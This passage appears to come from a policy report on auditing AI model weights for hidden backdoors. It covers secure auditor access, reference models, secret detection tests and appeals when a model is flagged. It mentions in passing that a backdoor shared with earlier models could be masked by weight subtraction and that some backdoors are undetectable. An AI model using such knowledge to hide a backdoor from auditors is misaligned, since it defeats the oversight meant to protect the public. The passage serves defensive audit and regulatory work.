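Developers have reason to keep their weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its protections. Sengupta and colleagues expect companies to resist transparency to protect their intellectual property, and suggest giving each institution only the information its role requires.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access to a model's weights with less risk of theft. An auditor could run approved tests through a special interface without downloading the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Contracts could add penalties for leaks. Many weight tests would suit this arrangement because their results are small. The layer-21 adapter detector, for example, reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. The auditor would need to run the test, since a developer who supplied the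 numbers could falsify them. The auditor should also confirm that the tested weights are the ones the company plans to release.

An auditor may have no reference set of comparable models to define what is normal, because the few companies that train the most advanced models use different designs and rarely share weights. The auditor could instead use earlier models from the company being audited, but if they have the same backdoor as the new model, subtracting their weights from the new model's could hide it.

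The auditor may also want to keep the test secret so that developers can't adapt to it. But then developers can't check whether the auditor applied it properly.

### Contesting a flag

A developer who loses a license should be able to challenge the reasons. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises due process under the SAFE AI Act, along with emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Konrad and colleagues want each AI system to have a documented appeals process, with a record of how long appeals take and how they end. They are concerned with people harmed by an AI system's decision, but a developer whose model is flagged for its internal structure needs a similar process.

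A detector can be as hard to explain as the model it flags. Huster and colleagues, for example, had no strong explanation for why even a simple weight statistic carried information about tampering. In the United States, a bank that refuses someone a loan has to give specific reasons. A regulator who could only tell a developer that a model's score was too high would be giving less explanation than the bank has to.

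At a minimum, the developer would need to know which feature the detector flagged, how that feature compares with the reference set, and how many clean models the detector has flagged. An independent expert could repeat a secret test to check the result without revealing the method. If a regulator had to disclose the whole method in an appeal, it could replace the test before the next round of licenses.

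The developer also needs a realistic way to overturn a flag. Nobody can prove that a large language model has no hidden trigger, and mathematical results show that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor with all the weights. If regulators required such proof, every flag would lead to a refusal. They could instead accept evidence that the flagged feature has an ordinary cause, or that removing it leaves the model's behavior unchanged on a large set of agreed tests.

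IAPP reports that a federal draft from June 2026 would have shielded verifiers from liability. This might encourage them to report weak but important evidence, but it could also leave a developer uncompensated for a careless false alarm. Under the July FRONTIER Act, PolicyRisk reports, verifiers could lose their licenses for material misrepresentation or loss of independence. Neither ground would cover an honest verifier with a poor detector, so a regulator would also have to check verifiers' error rates on models whose status it already knows.
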